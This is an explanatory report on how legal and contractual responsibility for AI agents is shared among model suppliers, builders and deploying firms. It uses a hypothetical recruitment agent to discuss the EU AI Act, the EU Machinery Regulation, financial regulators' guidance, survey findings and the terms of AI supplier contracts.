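| Travel firm | Applications, rankings and emails | What it uses the agent for, and which steps need approval | Complaints and poor hires | Its own use of the agent |
| Verification service | Its own data and software | Which queries it answers | An unusual number of queries | Its answers to the agent |

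The model supplier now releases a new version that ranks people lower if they have taken time off work. The supplier knows that it changed the model but never learns who missed out on a job. The builder has the rankings in its logs but little reason to study them until a customer complains. The travel firm deals with the candidates but may hire for months before anyone notices that parents returning to work no longer get interviews. The firm can then stop using the agent within minutes, but it cannot repair it or tell whether the fault lies in the model, the builder's instructions or the verification service.

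### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) divides the duties by role. The builder is the agent's *provider*, because it develops the system and sells it under its own name. The travel firm is the *deployer*, because it uses the system under its own authority. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain that EU law regulates the rented model and the agent separately, and that their providers may be different companies with different duties. The model supplier's duties include giving documentation to companies that build on its model.

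The Act does not define "agent". According to Nannini and colleagues, an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights it affects. The Act lists recruitment among the *high-risk* uses, which carry the strictest duties. It does not list holiday booking, so most of the duties described below would not apply to the travel firm's first agent.

**Article 14** requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The builder can put the necessary measures into the software or specify measures for the deployer to carry out. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

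- understand what it can and cannot do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse that output;
- interrupt the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The Act therefore requires more than a person pressing an approval button, though it does not generally require a person to approve each decision. Its weak point is automation bias, because knowing about the bias does not prevent it. Some decisions are also hard to reverse. The travel firm can withdraw a rejection email, but by then the candidate may have taken another job.

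**Article 26** sets out the deployer's duties. The travel firm must follow the builder's instructions, monitor the agent, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. If it has reason to think the agent presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the builder and the authorities and suspend its use of the agent. It must also keep the agent's automatic logs for at least six months, but only "to the extent such logs are under their control". The builder has a similar duty for the logs it holds, but the firm may find it hard to monitor an agent whose logs are on someone else's computers.

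Article 25 is meant to close such gaps along the supply chain. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with each company that supplies a component or service for it. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Free, open-source components are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The builder therefore needs agreements with the model supplier and the verification service. If the agent can find new services on the web by itself, the builder has no chance to sign agreements with their suppliers before the agent uses them.

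Under Article 25, a deployer also becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the travel firm's staff start ranking CVs with a general-purpose assistant that the firm rents for writing emails. The firm would probably become the provider of a high-risk system that it understands less well than anyone else involved. The original provider would normally have to help with information and technical access, but not if it has clearly specified, for example in its terms of use, that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception is fair to a supplier that gave a warning, but it leaves the travel firm with the full duty and no right to that help, so the firm should keep CVs out of the assistant.

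Most of these duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law postponed the high-risk rules with effect from 27 July 2026. For listed uses such as recruitment, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, they will apply from 2 August 2028, a year later than before.

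### Changes after approval

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a *substantial modification*. Under Article 3(23), a change to a system already on the market is substantial if

**the original assessment did not foresee it, and it either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.**

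For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) adds that a change is not substantial if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documentation. Applied to the recruitment agent, the rules would probably work like this:

| Change | New assessment? |
|---|---|
| The agent learns which interview times suit each office, within limits the builder documented | No |
| The supplier replaces the model, as the builder's assessment had planned for, and the agent passes the planned tests | No |
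| The supplier replaces the model unexpectedly, and the agent's accuracy falls below the required level | Yes |
| The travel firm uses the agent to choose which employees to dismiss | Yes, and the firm becomes the provider |

Anyone's change can count as a "substantial modification" under the EU AI Act, because Article 3(23) does not require the provider to have made it. A model supplier could therefore put the builder's agent out of compliance by changing the model without telling anyone. The builder can reduce this risk by using a fixed model version.

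Whether the exemption applies is less clear when an agent writes its own rules, because the builder can determine in advance only the test for admitting them. An authority might accept a strict test combined with firm limits on what the rules can affect. A cautious builder would assume that the exemption covers only changes whose range and effects the builder has described.

Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if their behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. This seems right, because a provider that cannot tell what changed cannot show that the change stayed within the approved limits. An agent that runs on a fixed model and records every new rule is much better placed to comply.

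They also found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents, and most of the technical standards that would turn the Act's requirements into detailed specifications were still working drafts. They advise starting with a complete list of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. They wrote before the 2026 amendments, which give companies more time but do not make drift easier to trace.

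### Machines that change their own behaviour

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which applies from 20 January 2027, deals with changing behaviour more directly. It has special rules for machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic", such as a warehouse robot that learns faster routes. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include the dangers it can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve. There are also conditions for the control system:

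- It must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its users may alter settings or rules, even while the machine is learning, if this could create a danger.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, which must remain available to the authorities for a year.
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.

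An independent body must assess any safety function that relies on self-evolving machine learning. A company that substantially modifies a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

This approach resembles run-time assurance, because the robot may learn any route inside its fence. The approach is harder to apply to the recruitment agent, because an unfair ranking crosses no physical boundary.

### Guidance for banks

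Financial regulators have gone further than most in describing how firms should oversee agents. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, published its final guidance on 15 October 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, and should oversee higher-risk uses more closely. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026) adds that the right amount of oversight also depends on the importance of the use and on the system's autonomy, complexity and explainability. Firms should consider other controls to compensate when a system is hard to explain.

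A bank might let an agent pay invoices of up to £1,000 to suppliers it has paid before, and require approval for larger sums and new accounts. The bank should also track the total paid, to catch a series of small payments, and review its approval rules whenever the agent gains a new tool. PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes the Financial Stability Board's warning that agents' capabilities can change when they receive new tools or prompts.

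The FSB's June draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), recommended treating AI systems as "synthetic employees". The final version drops this and warns that agents do not reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This counts against the argument that companies can supervise agents much as they supervise staff. According to the June draft, FSB decisions are not binding, so the guidance does not create legal duties.

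Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), by contrast, can fine firms and ban individuals from regulated work. It set out its expectations on 24 November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, firms must show that they understand their systems, how autonomous they are, what risks they create and how to control those risks "in real time and in stress situations". The firm and its senior managers stay responsible even if an outside company supplies the agent.

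Banks also have to deal with their customers' agents. A bank is then in much the same position as the verification service, because it receives a request without knowing how the agent arrived at it. The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms* reports that banks should work out how to recognise an agent, what it may do and what the customer has consented to, and should consider whether to accept payments that an agent has ordered.

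### How well firms understand what they buy

A survey that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026 suggests that many firms would find it hard to meet these expectations (Bank of England, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, 2026). *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, reports that 77% of firms relied on deep technical understanding for the AI systems they had developed themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from third parties. Firms therefore tend to know less about third-party systems, which made up 39% of all the reported systems and 53% of those that firms considered highly important.

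Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for highly important third-party systems. It also notes that only 105 of the 196 responding firms answered the full questionnaire, on which most of the detailed findings rest, and that the results describe those firms, not the whole industry. Firms also reported on themselves, so the figures reflect what they say they rely on, which may differ from what they understand.

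For now, most firms have limited the danger by restricting what their agents can do. Among those that answered in full, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to advise people who then made and carried out the decisions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. Even counting planned systems, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers.

A firm may also not need deep technical understanding. In the Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026), participants from banks and insurers said they could no longer rely on tracing how a complex model turns inputs into outputs. Several suggested concentrating on testing, monitoring and limits on the results. A firm could probably meet much of the FCA's expectation this way, because it doesn't need to see a model's weights to learn what an agent may do, how often it fails and how to stop it. But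 this approach requires continued monitoring, and the survey found that firms monitored and reviewed systems after deployment much less often than they checked them beforehand.

### What a contract can add

If the law doesn't give a firm access, the firm can try to negotiate it by contract. Lewis Silkin lists audit rights, incident management, model updates and liability among the subjects getting more attention in negotiations over AI contracts.

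A right to *audit* lets the travel firm, or an expert it appoints, examine the builder's tests and logs. An audit could show whether the builder ever tested how the agent treats candidates with career breaks, though it cannot make the model's answers easy to explain. If another customer had already found the fault, a duty to report incidents would also let the travel firm learn of it without having to discover it from its own rejected applicants.

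Notice of a change has to pass through every company in the chain. Suppose the model supplier gives the builder 14 days' notice of a new version, and the builder takes five days to assess it and tell its customers. The travel firm then has nine days. If it needs ten to test the agent, the notice is too short, even though both companies have kept their promises. The firm should ask what notice the supplier has promised the builder before it relies on the builder's promise.

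A *power to suspend* lets the firm stop using the agent without breaking the contract or paying for the idle time. Many financial firms would find this power hard to use. Lewis Silkin reports that firms classed many cloud suppliers as both critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested their plans for leaving. The firm should also check when the supplier may suspend the service, because a supplier that can cut off access without notice is a danger to the home-care company.

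*Liability* terms can provide compensation for harm but do not prevent it, and they often cap the amount. Suppose the travel firm pays its model supplier €2,000 a month, and the contract caps compensation at a year's fees (€24,000). If an update causes 280 faulty bookings that cost €400 each to fix, the loss is €112,000, and the supplier would pay at most about a fifth of it.

A small buyer may get none of these terms. In the survey, the three largest suppliers of models over the internet accounted for 54% of firms' relationships with such suppliers, and the three largest cloud companies accounted for 79% of relationships with cloud companies. Even large financial firms have trouble with updates. AI Consortium's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records the February meeting of a discussion group of industry experts run by the Bank of England and the FCA. Members said they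 had limited control over suppliers' changes, which often came at short notice.

The travel firm could buy through a larger builder that has negotiated better terms, or join other customers in paying for a shared audit. It could also run a model with published weights, which nobody else can replace without the firm's agreement. If none of this is practical, the firm has to rely on the limits it can enforce itself and give the agent less to do.

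### Suppliers or deployers

British regulators have mostly placed the duty on deployers. Under the Competition and Markets Authority's guidance on consumer law, as summarised by Legal 500, a business that uses an outside supplier remains responsible for what its agent does. Unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, the guidance covers ordinary consumer services such as the travel firm's booking agent.

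There are good reasons to hold the deployer responsible. The deployer chooses the purpose, knows who might be harmed and decides whether to use an agent at all. A model supplier with thousands of customers cannot foresee that one of them will use its model to reject job applicants. A customer whose holiday is ruined also needs one company to complain to, and should not have to work out which of four companies made the mistake. If deployers could pass the blame to suppliers, they would have less reason to test what they buy.

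The case for duties on suppliers rests on their access to the model and the testing time they can save. Suppose 500 firms use the same model, and each needs 40 hours to test a new version, for a total of 20,000 hours. If the supplier spent 400 hours on common tests and published the results, each firm might need only ten hours to test its own use, and the total would fall to 5,400 hours (400 + 500 × 10). More importantly, only the supplier can correct a fault in the model, and the correction then reaches every customer.

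Britain's *critical third parties* regime already gives financial regulators direct powers over outside companies on which the financial system depends, once the Treasury has designated them. City AM's *UK financial system exposed to 'serious harm' from AI risks* reported in January 2026 that the Treasury had designated no technology company in more than a year. A parliamentary committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud suppliers by the end of 2026. The article also mentions an outage at Amazon's cloud business that affected two British banks, Lloyds and Halifax, neither of which could have repaired it. In Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks*, the responsible minister said in April that she expected to make the first decisions that year.

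Regulators have been less eager for new rules. The FCA's chief data officer told the committee that existing rules had enough "regulatory bite", but the committee disagreed. The existing rules make banks responsible for the agents they use, but fining a bank cannot make an outside supplier disclose a change. Designation would help only with the largest suppliers and only in finance, so the travel firm would gain little directly.

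Supplier duties also have drawbacks. To monitor how customers use a model, a supplier might have to read their confidential data. A supplier liable for every use might raise its prices or refuse to serve hospitals and small firms.

The best division would assign each duty to a company that already has the power to carry it out. Model suppliers should give notice of changes, keep old versions available for a reasonable time, and report serious faults. Builders should limit what their agents can do, keep usable logs, and provide a working way to stop the agents. Deployers should decide whether the use is acceptable, train its overseers, and answer to the people it affects. A deployer that pays for another company's mistake should be able to recover the money from that company.

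The law does not yet guarantee all of this, so deployers have to decide what to do when they lack some of it. If the travel firm cannot get notice of changes to the model behind its recruitment agent, it can still let the agent sort applications and arrange interviews, but an employee should read each CV before the firm rejects anyone.
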